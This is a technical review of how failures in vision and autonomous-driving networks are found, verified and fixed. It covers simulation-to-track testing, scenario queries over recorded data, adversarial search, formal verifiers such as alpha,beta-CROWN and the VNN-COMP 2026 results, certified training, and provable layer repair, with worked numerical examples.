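In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues checked simulated failures on a test track in California. Their car ran Apollo 3.5, an open-source self-driving program, and they built a detailed 3D copy of the track for the simulator. In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, stops, and walks on. A Scenic program varied the delay before the pedestrian set off (7 to 15 seconds), the distance walked before stopping (4 to 7 metres) and the length of the pause (1 to 3 seconds).

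The centres of the car and the pedestrian had to stay more than 2.5 metres apart. That leaves about 0.4 metres in front of the bumper but 1.5 metres beside the car, so a violation at the side may not be a near miss.

About 2% of 1,294 simulations were unsafe. The researchers plotted the smallest distance in each simulation against the settings and picked seven cases from the plots. They left out one group of failures with long delays because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them. They ran the seven cases 23 times on the track, using a dummy on a motorised platform.

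| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The car hit the dummy in one of the five unsafe runs in the first row. The paper states that 62.5% of the unsafe test cases and 93.3% of the safe ones had the same outcome on the track, but these are percentages of runs, not test cases. Even if the eight runs behind the 62.5% figure were independent, its 95% confidence interval would be about 24% to 91%.

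Simulation was still a good way to choose the tests. If 2% of randomly chosen settings are unsafe, 23 random runs would have only about a 37% chance of including at least one unsafe run, and the researchers got six. Track tests also take a lot of labor. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half-day for about 25 runs.

Safe results in simulation were less reliable than the 93.3% suggests. In the only unsafe run of a case that was safe in simulation, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. In one run of a clearly safe case, the car came within 2.79 metres, and in another case the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs.

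Some of this variation arose because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. Fremont and colleagues therefore used the actual timings from four track runs to simulate each run five more times. They compared the paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst mismatch between two timed paths and counts one second as much as one metre. On average, the real paths were 5 to 11 units from the simulated ones, while repeated simulations were 1 to 4 units from each other. The simulator reproduced the general course of a run, but not closely enough for a guarantee about the simulated car to apply to the real one.

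The researchers attribute only one of the six unsafe runs, the collision, to perception, because Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. They attribute another to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path and the other four to planning, because Apollo kept switching between yielding and overtaking. Retraining the detector would therefore have prevented at most one of the six. Apollo's detector also used laser scans, so these results provide little evidence about how well simulated camera images represent real ones.

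### Finding the same scene in recorded data

Track tests cost too much to repeat for every simulated failure. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) proposes looking for the failure in data that cars have already recorded. An engineer describes the failure as a Scenic program, finds recorded scenes that match it, runs the detector on the real images, and checks its output against the existing labels.

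A recorded scene matches if the program could have generated it. Suppose a program puts the camera car on a road and another car 4 to 10 metres ahead, outside any intersection. In one recording, the second car is 7 metres ahead. The algorithm checks one property at a time:

1. Is the camera car on a road, according to the map?
2. Does its heading follow the road there?
3. Is there a distance between 4 and 10 metres that would put the second car at its recorded position? Here, 7 works.
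4. Does the second car's heading follow the road?
5. Is the second car outside every intersection?

If the second car were 12 metres ahead, no permitted distance would work, so the check would stop at step 3. A solver for equations and inequalities answers the first four questions. After each "yes", the algorithm replaces the property with its recorded value, which keeps the next problem small. Sometimes a program places two cars relative to a point that the recording doesn't contain, such as a random spot on the kerb. The solver must then check both positions together, because both must be consistent with the same spot.

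A recording may also contain several cars, any of which could be the second car in the program. Extra objects don't prevent a match, but the algorithm tries the possible assignments, so its running time grows exponentially with the number of objects.

The program also needs some tolerance. Real cars are rarely exactly parallel to the road, so a program that required them to be would match almost nothing. Several of the test programs allow headings up to 15° from the road's direction.

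Kim and colleagues used the algorithm to search 700 images from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, for five scenarios, and asked three people to do the same. The algorithm returned 69 matches, including all 49 on which the three people agreed. Of the other 20, 12 were correct matches that the people had overlooked, and 8 were false matches caused by errors in the recorded positions, such as a pedestrian on the pavement whose recorded position was in the intersection. The algorithm took between 7 and 40 minutes per scenario, while a person needed about an hour for all five, so it saves labour more than time.

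The experiments tested only the matching and did not run a detector on the matched scenes. The five scenarios had 58, 7, 2, 2 and 0 matches, which might have been too few to show whether a detector's failures in simulation also occur in real scenes. For example, a detector that fails on 20% of scenes of some type, both simulated and real, will still get all seven real scenes right about 21% of the time.

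The labels also limit what an engineer can look for. In this experiment, they gave only each object's position, heading and type. That would be enough to look for squeezeDet's trouble with close cars, but not its trouble with particular car models.

### Altered photographs and harder questions

A photograph has no list of scene settings to supply the correct answer, so Duan and colleagues start with a labelled photograph and text that the model handles correctly. They encode the photograph as a grid of entries from a fixed set of visual elements, swap the most common entries for others, and turn the grid back into a picture. Other programs reword the text. The new input keeps the original answer if the judge, a model called Llama-4-Maverick, finds that the answer still applies. The judge makes this check before receiving the tested model's output, which it then assesses.

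Graduate students checked samples of the confirmed failures and agreed with 89% to 95% of them, depending on the task and the type of failure. Together with the 81.7% confirmation rate, this suggests that about three quarters of the apparent failures were real. Altering only the picture was the most reliable method, with 86% to 92% of failures confirmed, compared with 77% to 87% for rewording the text. For example, rewording a true statement about a number of objects can easily make it false.

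Some failures appear only when both the picture and the text change. One model correctly answered that some doughnuts were brown, even when either the shading or the wording of the question changed, but it answered "yellow" when both changed. Qwen3-VL-32B, an openly available model, had 112 to 176 such failures per 1,000 combined tests, depending on the task. The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B had 148 to 250, and two commercial models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had 122 to 194. Much stronger models exist as of late 2026 and may fail less often.

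Every picture had passed through the image encoder, so these are not quite failures on real photographs. In the main experiments, encoding alone changed the tested model's output for 4% to 9% of the original photographs.

In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) vary the questions and leave the photographs unaltered. They train a second model to generate questions about 1,000 ordinary photographs. This model receives a reward when a judge finds the question valid and the tested model's answer wrong, and the reward is larger if the question differs from earlier ones. Qwen3-VL-8B failed on 29% of the valid questions generated by a small model and 39% of those generated by a larger one.

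In a test on a smaller model, removing the reward for variety raised the failure rate from 48% to 67%, but the questioner then relied on a narrow set of question types. Cross-entropy sampling similarly tended to find failures that resembled one another.

The reported figures rely on another model, Gemini 3 Flash, to classify questions as valid or invalid and answers as right or wrong. People agreed with 80% of its classifications of questions and 75% of its classifications of answers. Errors on this scale could account for much of the reported failure rate. If Gemini misclassified a quarter of both the right and the wrong answers, a true failure rate of 9% would appear as 29%. People were probably wrong in some of the disagreements, so the real distortion may be smaller. But one of the paper's examples of a complex question asks for the traffic light "south-west" of a stop sign, which is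 hard to interpret in a photograph.

Neither study retrained a model on the failures it found. *VisionFoundry* (2026) proposes training models on synthetic images, made without human labelling, to improve weak visual skills of this kind.

### Pictures labelled by their prompts

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, took the correct label for a generated picture from its prompt. They asked Imagen, an image generator, for a realistic photograph of a fly and gave the result to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They counted the picture as a failure if the network's top three answers included neither a fly nor a closely related category.

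Flamingo, a captioning model, then described the failed picture in short sentences, for example that the fly was on a yellow flower and the background was green. The researchers added these sentences to the request, generated new pictures and measured whether failures became more common. They tested the sentences one at a time and identified the flower as the likely cause. The network failed on 0.48% of all fly pictures but 4.11% of those with a flower, and the share it classified as bees rose from 0.0014% to 0.72%.

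Searching for failures in generated pictures is inefficient. ResNet-50 failed on 8% of ImageNet's test photographs of flies, about 17 times the rate for generated ones, perhaps because the generator tends to produce typical views. The researchers had to generate 9.1 million pictures to measure how often the network mistook an ordinary Persian cat for a snow leopard.

Image generators also don't always produce what the prompt requests. *FineGRAIN* (2025) lists 27 specific ways they go wrong. Wiles and colleagues checked 2,000 generated pictures and found that 3.95% didn't show the requested object, including 1.45% that showed something from a different family of objects.

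But they took this sample from all the generated pictures, so the share of wrong labels among the reported failures could be much higher. If Imagen draws a maraca instead of an ocarina and the network recognises the maraca, the search records a failure. Suppose 10,000 pictures include 145 such mistakes and 100 real failures. The search would then report 245 failures, 59% of them false. The actual share may well be lower, since Imagen systematically misrepresented only one category, porcupines, but the study doesn't measure it.

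The researchers used Google Image Search to check whether the failures also occurred in real photographs. ResNet-50 misclassified none of 30 flies as bees, but it misclassified two of 30 flies on flowers. They then tested 36 other confusions, using 100 photographs for each description and five ResNet-50 networks. Six of the confusions appeared, and each was more common for the more detailed description. For example, the networks classified 1.1% of robins as hummingbirds, but 10.3% of flying robins.

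The other 30 confusions didn't appear at all. Wiles and colleagues suggest that there were too few photographs to reveal them, which is plausible for a confusion that affects one picture in a thousand, but not for the most common ones. ResNet-50 had mistaken 42% of the generated pictures of white, fluffy feather boas for Maltese dogs, but none of the five networks made this mistake on any of the real photographs. Either the search results didn't fit the description or the failure mostly affects generated pictures.

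The researchers collected 9,536 generated pictures that had fooled a vision transformer and retrained on four fifths of them, mixed with ImageNet photographs so that the generated pictures made up 5% of each batch. Accuracy on the remaining fifth was 88.1%, compared with 5.6% without the generated pictures in training. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 82.57% to 82.11%, or about 230 more errors on 50,000 photographs. This loss is small but larger than the variation across five training runs.

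The gain of more than 80 points is hard to interpret. The transformer may have learned to handle unusual scenes, or it may only have adapted to Imagen's pictures. The test pictures came from the same generator as the training pictures, and probably from many of the same captions. The researchers didn't test the retrained transformer on real photographs of the same scenes or train another network on ordinary generated pictures.

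### Web photographs judged by people

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) describes AdaVision, a tool that searches real photographs and lets a person judge the results. The photographs come from LAION-5B, a collection of 5 billion images from the web. The user types a topic, such as "stop sign", and the tool retrieves photographs and runs the model on them. The user marks each result as a pass, a fail or off topic. The next search combines the topic with features of the photographs the model failed on, so it tends to return similar ones. GPT-3, a language model, suggests further topics.

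In a study, 40 users found nearly twice as many failures this way as with a search that ignored earlier ones. For instance, they found that Google's commercial object detector missed stop signs partly covered by snow.

A person confirms each failure, but a topic is only worth fixing if the model also fails on new photographs of it. ViT-H/14, a very large classifier, failed on 28% of new photographs from AdaVision's topics, compared with 1.3% of ordinary web photographs of the same objects. In the two versions of Domino, an automatic method that groups errors and captions each group, 33% and 62% of the proposed topics made no sense or left out the object. The usable topics had failure rates of only 7% to 9%.

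Gao and colleagues then fine-tuned ViT-H/14 on 600 photographs from 30 of AdaVision's topics, covering six kinds of object. As a control, they fine-tuned it on 600 ordinary web photographs of the same objects. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test photographs | Before | Ordinary photographs | AdaVision photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure topics, new images from LAION-5B | 72.6 | 82.5 | 91.2 |
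| Failure topics, images from Google | 76.7 | 82.9 | 90.6 |
| Contrasting topics | 91.3 | 90.8 | 91.9 |
| ImageNet | 88.4 | 88.5 | 88.4 |
| Same six objects in five harder test sets | 78.0 | 82.1 | 84.0 |

More than half of the 18.6-point gain in the first row came from training on ordinary photographs, and choosing photographs from the failure topics added the other 8.7 points. That 8.7-point advantage was almost as large on photographs from Google, so it doesn't depend on the collection that supplied the training images. The comparison therefore supports training on the failures.

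The contrasting topics check whether a network avoids a mistake only by giving a particular answer less often. ViT-H/14, for example, had often classified lemons next to tea as consommé, so the researchers also tested it on pictures of consommé. Accuracy on 19 such topics did not fall.

The experiment covered only six kinds of object and one round of repair, and the researchers warn that smaller networks may forget more of what they had learned. Labeling is also this easy only for classification, where the topic names the object. If a detector misses a stop sign, a "fail" mark doesn't record where the sign is, so someone has to draw a box around it before the photograph can be used for training.

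## Formal verifiers as the source of counterexamples

AdaVision's users could find failures but couldn't prove that none were left. A formal verifier such as α,β-CROWN can do either.

### What a verifier takes in and returns

A verifier needs a trained network, a set of allowed inputs, a set of forbidden outputs and a time limit. Suppose an engineer wants to check whether small changes to a CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat can make the network misclassify it, with a perturbation budget of 2/255. The allowed inputs are all images whose 3,072 colour values are each within 2 levels of the original. The forbidden outputs are those in which another category scores at least as high as "cat".

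A verifier searches for an allowed input that produces a forbidden output. It returns "SAT" (satisfiable) with a counterexample, returns "UNSAT" (unsatisfiable) if it proves that no such input exists, or runs out of time (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026, *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*).

Much of this work concerns networks built from ReLU neurons, which output a weighted sum of their inputs, or zero if that sum is negative. Verifying such networks exactly is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

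### Bounding a network with two neurons

Let *x* be the change in one pixel's brightness, from −2 to 2 levels, and suppose a network computes its margin like this:

*a* = ReLU(*x*)

*b* = ReLU(*x* + 1)

margin = *a* − *b* + 1.2

The network's answer is right as long as the margin is positive. When *x* is 0 or more, the margin is *x* − (*x* + 1) + 1.2 = 0.2, which is its lowest value.

The simplest way to look for a proof is to compute an interval for each neuron. Here *a* lies between 0 and 2. The sum *x* + 1 lies between −1 and 3, so *b* lies between 0 and 3. The margin is therefore at least 0 − 3 + 1.2 = −1.8. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful, because it combines *a* = 0, which requires *x* to be 0 or less, with *b* = 3, which requires *x* to be 2.

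CROWN, the method at the core of α,β-CROWN, avoids some of this looseness by writing the bounds in terms of *x*. If a neuron's sum *z* can range from a negative number ℓ to a positive number *u*, its output is at most *u*(*z* − ℓ)/(*u* − ℓ), a straight line joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph. Its output is also at least α*z*, where the slope α can be anything from 0 to 1. In the example, *b* is at most 0.75(*x* + 2) and *a* is at least α*x*, so

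margin ≥ α*x* − 0.75(*x* + 2) + 1.2 = (α − 0.75)*x* − 0.3

With α = 1, the bound is −0.8, reached at *x* = −2. With α = 0.75, the terms in *x* cancel and the bound is −0.3. α,β-CROWN chooses such slopes by gradient ascent, but here even the best slope gives a negative bound and therefore a false alarm.

The remaining looseness comes from unstable neurons. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, define these as neurons whose sum could be either negative or positive. Both neurons here are unstable. The verifier can split *a* into its two cases and bound each one separately:

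- If *x* is 0 or less, *a* is 0. The sum *x* + 1 is at most 1, so *b* is at most 1 and the margin is at least 0 − 1 + 1.2 = 0.2.
- If *x* is 0 or more, both neurons simply pass on their sums, so the margin is exactly *x* − (*x* + 1) + 1.2 = 0.2.

Both bounds are positive, which completes the proof. This procedure is called branch and bound. If the constant had been 0.8 instead of 1.2, the second case would have given a margin of exactly −0.2, and any *x* from 0 to 2 would have been a real counterexample.

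With a single input, splitting a neuron is the same as splitting the range of *x*. Splitting the input range works well for controllers with a few inputs, and is the main method Li and colleagues describe. But halving the range of every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces, so verifiers for image networks usually split neurons. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to extra adjustable numbers that bring the condition from each split (such as *x* ≤ 0) into the bound.

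The number of cases can double with each split, so it matters which case the verifier examines first. In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) prioritise the cases most likely to contain a counterexample, judging by how negative each case's bound is and how many splits led to the case. In tests on 690 problems, their method was up to 80 times faster than existing methods on CIFAR-10. It helped most when a counterexample existed, since the search can stop at the first one.

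Elsaleh and colleagues record combinations of neuron states that the verifier has already ruled out, which made a series of related checks up to 1.9 times faster. But the records are valid only for the same network and the same or a narrower check, so a loop that retrains the network after every counterexample would have to discard them each time.

### Attacks find most of the counterexamples

Verifiers start with a gradient attack because it takes a fraction of a second and one success rules out a proof of robustness. *Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026) reports that quick attacks found counterexamples for 40% of 512 MNIST images at a perturbation budget of 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, so only the other 60% needed formal checking. The paper's certification results are less credible. For one network, the share of verified images rises from 18% to 78% as the budget grows from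 0.01 to 0.08, although any image that is safe at the larger budget must also be safe at the smaller one.

Better evidence comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural-network verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple, which runs a PGD attack and then computes linear bounds once, without splitting. On the main set of problems, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, α,β-CROWN, which found 1,182. But SuperSimple produced only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN.

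The gap in counterexamples was even smaller for some image classifiers. On the CIFAR-100 problems, each tool found 33. On TinyImageNet, which has 64 × 64 photographs in 200 categories, SuperSimple found 35 and α,β-CROWN found 38. This comparison may overstate how well the attack works, because the organisers of these problem sets deliberately kept some images with known adversarial examples and removed many that were easy to prove safe. The problems that no tool solved could also have counterexamples that are hard to find.

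Researchers built the networks in the SoundnessBench problem set to have counterexamples that standard attacks tend to miss. The verifier α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples in 60 of these problems, while SuperSimple found none. Gradient attacks also have trouble with networks whose neurons output only +1 or −1, because the gradient is zero almost everywhere. On traffic-sign classifiers of this kind, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples in 45 problems, and SuperSimple solved none.

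For ordinary image classifiers, a verifier seems to find few counterexamples that a good attack misses. An engineer who only wants more training images would do better to use the computing time for attacks.

### How large a network can be

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on six of the competition's vision problem sets. A dash marks the three sets for which Ladner and colleagues do not give budgets.

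| Images and network | Weights | Allowed change | Problems | Solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNets | 2.5–3.8 million | – | 200 | 80.0% | 127 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet | 3.6 million | – | 200 | 88.5% | 139 | 38 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 138 million | From one pixel to all pixels | 18 | 100% | 18 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 1/255 | 200 | 61.5% | 123 | 0 |
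| Object detection, reduced YOLOv2 | Unclear | – | 72 | 91.7% | 66 | 0 |
| Indoor objects, convolutional networks | 0.5–7.4 million | Camera moves of about 0.01 mm or 0.00025° | 100 | 99.0% | 93 | 6 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many weights as the larger transformer, yet α,β-CROWN solved all the VGG-16 verification problems, some of which allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. They are hard to verify because their attention layers multiply and divide quantities that all depend on the image, and linear bounds on these operations are loose.

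The shares of instances solved also aren't certified accuracies, because the organisers had removed many images that were easy to verify and, for the transformers, images on which an attack succeeded. The indoor set is closer to the rendered scenes in earlier experiments, because the allowed change is a camera movement, but the movements are far too small to matter to a robot.

A different tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. The competition accepts a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, and none did for these images. ACT received ten penalties on other problem sets for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, so its perfect score needs independent confirmation.

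The runner-up, Vibecheck, came within 3% of the winner's total score. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool, Claude Code.

### Training on counterexamples or on bounds

A verifier can supply counterexamples for a CEGIS loop, but an engineer can also train directly on the verifier's bounds. In certified training, the program computes a bound on the worst case for each training image and adjusts the weights to improve that bound. The bound is computed using operations such as addition and multiplication, so it has a gradient with respect to the weights, like the usual loss.

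Suppose *b* in the two-neuron network has an adjustable weight *w*, so that the margin is *a* − *wb* + 1.2. With *w* = 1, the margin is always at least 0.2, so there is no counterexample and CEGIS would not change the network. But the interval bound is 1.2 − 3*w*, which is −1.8 when *w* = 1. Certified training would therefore reduce *w* to below 0.4, where the bound is positive.

A verifier can check the resulting network almost instantly, without splitting anything. However, the original network had no failures, so the training changed it only to make the proof easier. In a large network, restrictions like this leave less freedom to fit ordinary images, which is probably one reason certified training reduces clean accuracy so much.

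Newer methods therefore avoid optimising the full interval bound alone. Das and colleagues describe SABR, which computes bounds only for small, carefully chosen parts of the allowed region, and TAPS, which combines interval bounds with PGD. A third method, MTL-IBP, minimises a weighted average of the loss on attacked images and the interval bound on the loss. SABR and TAPS do not optimise a true bound on the worst case, so a verifier still has to check the finished network.

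Li and colleagues describe a combination of certified training and CEGIS for controllers. The program divides the input range into pieces and computes a lower bound on the margin for each one. The loss for a piece is zero if its bound is positive, and otherwise the amount by which the bound falls below zero. The program splits pieces whose bounds stay negative, and it can add counterexamples to the training data as a safeguard. Dividing the input range this finely is practical with a few inputs but not with thousands of pixels.

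### Certified accuracy against clean accuracy

Kaulen used MTL-IBP, which Ladner and colleagues describe as state of the art for certified robustness, to train six networks for the competition. The verifier α,β-CROWN then ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. For each network, the table gives the share of images classified correctly, the share proved robust, and the share on which the verifier ran out of time.

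| Images and budget | Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Undecided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 |

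At 2/255, the wide network has lower certified accuracy than the narrow one but may be more robust. If every undecided image were safe, its true robust accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the narrow network. The verifier's time limit affects the result as much as the network does.

At 8/255, the verifier decided nearly every image, so the low scores reflect the networks' lack of robustness. The better network's true robust accuracy is between 35.5% and 36.8%. The top adversarially trained network on RobustBench scores 73.71% under attack at the same budget, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%. It is probably much more robust than the certified network, though it had far more training data and nobody has proved a useful lower limit on its robust accuracy.

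### Replacing the camera with a generative model

A requirement for a whole vehicle, such as TaxiNet's, involves every picture the camera might take, and no simple formula describes those pictures. In 2022, Katz and colleagues replaced the camera of a taxiing system with a generative adversarial network (GAN) trained to generate images like those from a simulator. The GAN takes the plane's distance from the centreline, its heading and two numbers for other variation, and produces a tiny greyscale view. Connecting the GAN to the taxiing network gives a function of four numbers.

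A verifier can bound such a function's output over a range of positions and headings, calculate where the plane could be a moment later, and repeat. The main difficulty is that each step starts from the previous step's overestimate of where the plane could be, so the error accumulates.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applied this approach to an automatic braking system. The car starts up to 60 metres from a stationary obstacle at up to 30 metres per second, and the researchers divided these starting conditions into 10,000 cells. An earlier study by Cai and colleagues, using the same GAN, had proved 2,669 cells safe, found failures in 3,463 and left 3,868 undecided. Akinwande and colleagues decided every cell, proving 6,536 safe and finding failures in 3,464.

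All but one of the undecided cells therefore turned out to be safe, and the new work found failures in the other. It took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, about 1,030 of them on the undecided cells. The failures came from simulating randomly chosen starting conditions, not from the bounds. As in the competition, the formal part of the method contributed proofs but hardly any counterexamples.

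Most of the failures would also be useless for retraining the network that estimates distance, because braking could not have prevented them. At full braking, the simulated car decelerates at about 7.9 m/s² and needs 57 metres to stop from top speed. No controller could stop it in time from roughly 32% of the starting conditions, and 34.6% of all cells failed.

The proofs cover every starting condition in a cell and every picture the generator can draw within its permitted settings, but not the pictures the camera itself takes. The GAN's pictures are a poor match for the simulator's, with a structural similarity of 0.449 on a scale where 1 means identical. Akinwande and colleagues built a more faithful generator, called a world model, for a colour version of the problem. Its pictures scored 0.823, and its adjustable settings represent physical conditions such as lighting, so an engineer can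 tell which conditions a proof covers. With this generator they proved 4,677 cells safe, found failures in 3,498 and left 1,825 undecided, nearly all of which they had yet to analyse.

Even the better generator was trained on simulated images, and no proof links its output to that of a real camera. If it never generates a shadow or a crossing runway, the proof omits those situations without warning. The less accurate distance network was also easier to verify. In a ten-hour comparison, the researchers verified 120 cells with a small convolutional network but only 10 with the original attention-based network, whose average error was less than half as large (0.17 metres against 0.38).

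### Rounding errors in verified networks

Most proofs treat a network as if it used exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds after each operation. Single-precision arithmetic, which is standard for neural networks, can't represent 16,777,217, so it rounds that number to 16,777,216. Suppose a network computes its margin as 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 − 0.5. The exact answer is 0.5, but a computer that works from left to right loses the 1 and gets −0.5. A correct proof that the exact network's margin is positive would then not hold for the program that runs.

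Rounding errors in trained networks are normally small, but a verifier may certify an image whose margin is even smaller. In 2020, Jia and Rinard showed how to find such cases deliberately. They adjusted the brightness of an image until a verifier only just certified it, then searched within the allowed perturbation for a version that the network misclassified when run. They found adversarial examples for networks and images that the verifier had certified as robust. The verifier also rounds, so it can compute a positive bound when the exact value is slightly negative.

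One remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and to widen each neuron's range by the largest rounding error possible when the network runs. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, describes its calculations as sound for floating-point arithmetic on an ordinary processor, but it uses graphics processors for large networks. A simpler option is to accept a proof only if the margin exceeds a proven limit on the total rounding error. Akinwande and colleagues recalculate apparent failures at higher precision, which guards against false counterexamples but not against false proofs.

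The competition changed its rules for this reason. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a requirement while another submitted a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample could overrule a proof only if its input lay exactly within the limits and a fixed version of a standard program computed a forbidden output. A counterexample whose output fell short of the forbidden range by up to 0.0001 still earned points but could not overrule a proof. This makes the judging repeatable, though a different program or processor could still give a different answer for the same image.

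Networks that calculate only with whole numbers can avoid rounding. One of the competition's three traffic-sign classifiers uses only +1 and −1 as weights. It classified 81.5% of German signs correctly, compared with 95.3% and 96.5% for the two with some ordinary weights, though its smaller input images may explain part of the difference. Exact arithmetic did not make verification easy, since no tool proved any of the 45 traffic-sign problems safe.

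## Editing a network so that known counterexamples are provably fixed

A verifier can show that a network fails, but it doesn't correct the network. Retraining may leave some counterexamples uncorrected, and it can undo earlier fixes, as it did with squeezeDet. Repair starts from the trained network and a list of inputs with their required outputs. It looks for a small change to the weights that makes the network correct on every input in the list, just as the solver in CEGIS has to satisfy its whole list.

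Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to edit networks with hundreds of thousands of weights so that known counterexamples are provably fixed. Repair needs only the network and the list of counterexamples. They point out that retraining can take days or weeks, and that the original training images may be private or lost.

### A repair with two adjustable numbers

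The two-neuron network used earlier to explain verification fails if its last constant is 0.8. Here it is again, with two of its numbers named so that a repair can change them:

*a* = ReLU(*x*)

*b* = ReLU(*vx* + *c*), where *v* = 1 and *c* = 1

margin = *a* − *b* + 0.8

The margin is −0.2 for every *x* from 0 to 2. Suppose a search has found the counterexample *x* = 2, and the repair must raise the margin there to at least 0.1. Both neurons are on at *x* = 2, meaning that their sums are positive and they pass them on unchanged. If the repair lowers *v* by *p* and *c* by *r*, the new margin is

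2 − (2(1 − *p*) + 1 − *r*) + 0.8 = −0.2 + 2*p* + *r*

Therefore, 2*p* + *r* must be at least 0.3. The smallest total change that meets this requirement is *p* = 0.15 and *r* = 0, which gives *v* = 0.85.

This is a linear program, which minimises a total subject to inequalities in which the unknowns are only added together or multiplied by fixed numbers. Standard software solves very large linear programs. For an image classifier, the unknowns are the changes to all the weights in one layer. Each listed image adds one inequality for every wrong category, requiring the correct category to score higher than that one.

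The inequalities are linear only if every neuron stays on or stays off. A change to one layer is then multiplied by fixed numbers as it passes through the later layers. Changing two layers at once would multiply one unknown by another, so the inequalities would no longer be linear. Even within one layer, a large enough change can switch neurons on or off, which makes the inequalities wrong. For an ordinary ReLU network, this makes repairing a single layer NP-hard.

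### Two copies of one network

Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid the switching by making two copies of the network. The first keeps its original weights and determines which neurons are on. The second uses those on/off states to compute the answer, and the repair changes only this second copy. These changes can't switch any neuron on or off, so the linear formula is exact however large they are. The solver either finds the smallest change to the chosen layer of the second copy that fixes the known counterexamples or proves that no such change exists.

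Unlike an ordinary ReLU network, the repaired network has to run both copies from the repaired layer onwards, and its output can jump. In the example, the first copy switches *b* on at *x* = −1, where the original sum is zero. In the second copy, the sum at that point is 0.15, so the margin drops suddenly from 0.8 to 0.65 as *x* passes −1. A larger jump near a photograph could let a tiny change in brightness alter the network's answer.

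The guarantee covers only the listed inputs. After the repair, the margin at *x* = 1 is −0.05, so the network still fails on an input close to the one it now gets right. The smallest change to the weights also may not be the one that least affects other images. Researchers call the resulting loss of accuracy on those images drawdown, and they have to measure it by testing.

### Repairing 752 difficult photographs

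Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the method on SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier with 727,626 weights, restricted to nine ImageNet categories. The network classified 93.6% of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 18.6% of 752 photographs from the difficult set that Hendrycks and colleagues had chosen. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired each of ten layers separately, using lists of 100 to 752 of these difficult photographs.

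For comparison, they fine-tuned the whole network on the same list until it got every photograph right, using two batch sizes. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in points, on about 500 ordinary photographs.

| Photographs on the list | Loss, best layer | Loss, worst layer | Time, best layer | Loss, fine-tuning | Time, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 39.0 | 2 min | 8.2–10.2 | 5–9 min |
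| 200 | 1.1 | 40.8 | 3 min | 9.6 | 12–27 min |
| 400 | 5.1 | 51.4 | 5 min | 11.1–13.8 | 34–69 min |
| 752 | 5.3 | 58.8 | 8 min | 13.4–15.4 | 82–153 min |

With all 752 photographs, the solver found a repair for seven of the ten layers, proved that none existed for two others, and ran out of time on the last. In the best case, the network's accuracy on the difficult photographs rose from 18.6% to 100%, but it made about 25 more errors on the ordinary ones.

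The amount of damage depends heavily on which layer is repaired. In the worst layer, even the smallest possible repair did far more damage than fine-tuning. The researchers picked the best layer using the same ordinary photographs on which they report the loss, so the figures are slightly optimistic. Repairing every layer in turn took 4 hours 10 minutes, longer than fine-tuning, but repairs to later layers consistently did less damage, so an engineer could start with those.

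Fine-tuning on the difficult photographs alone is also a weak baseline, because nothing in it preserves the network's original behaviour. Mixing in ordinary photographs would probably have reduced the loss of accuracy on them. A version that changed one layer and stopped early lost no accuracy on ordinary photographs but got at most 28% of the listed photographs right.

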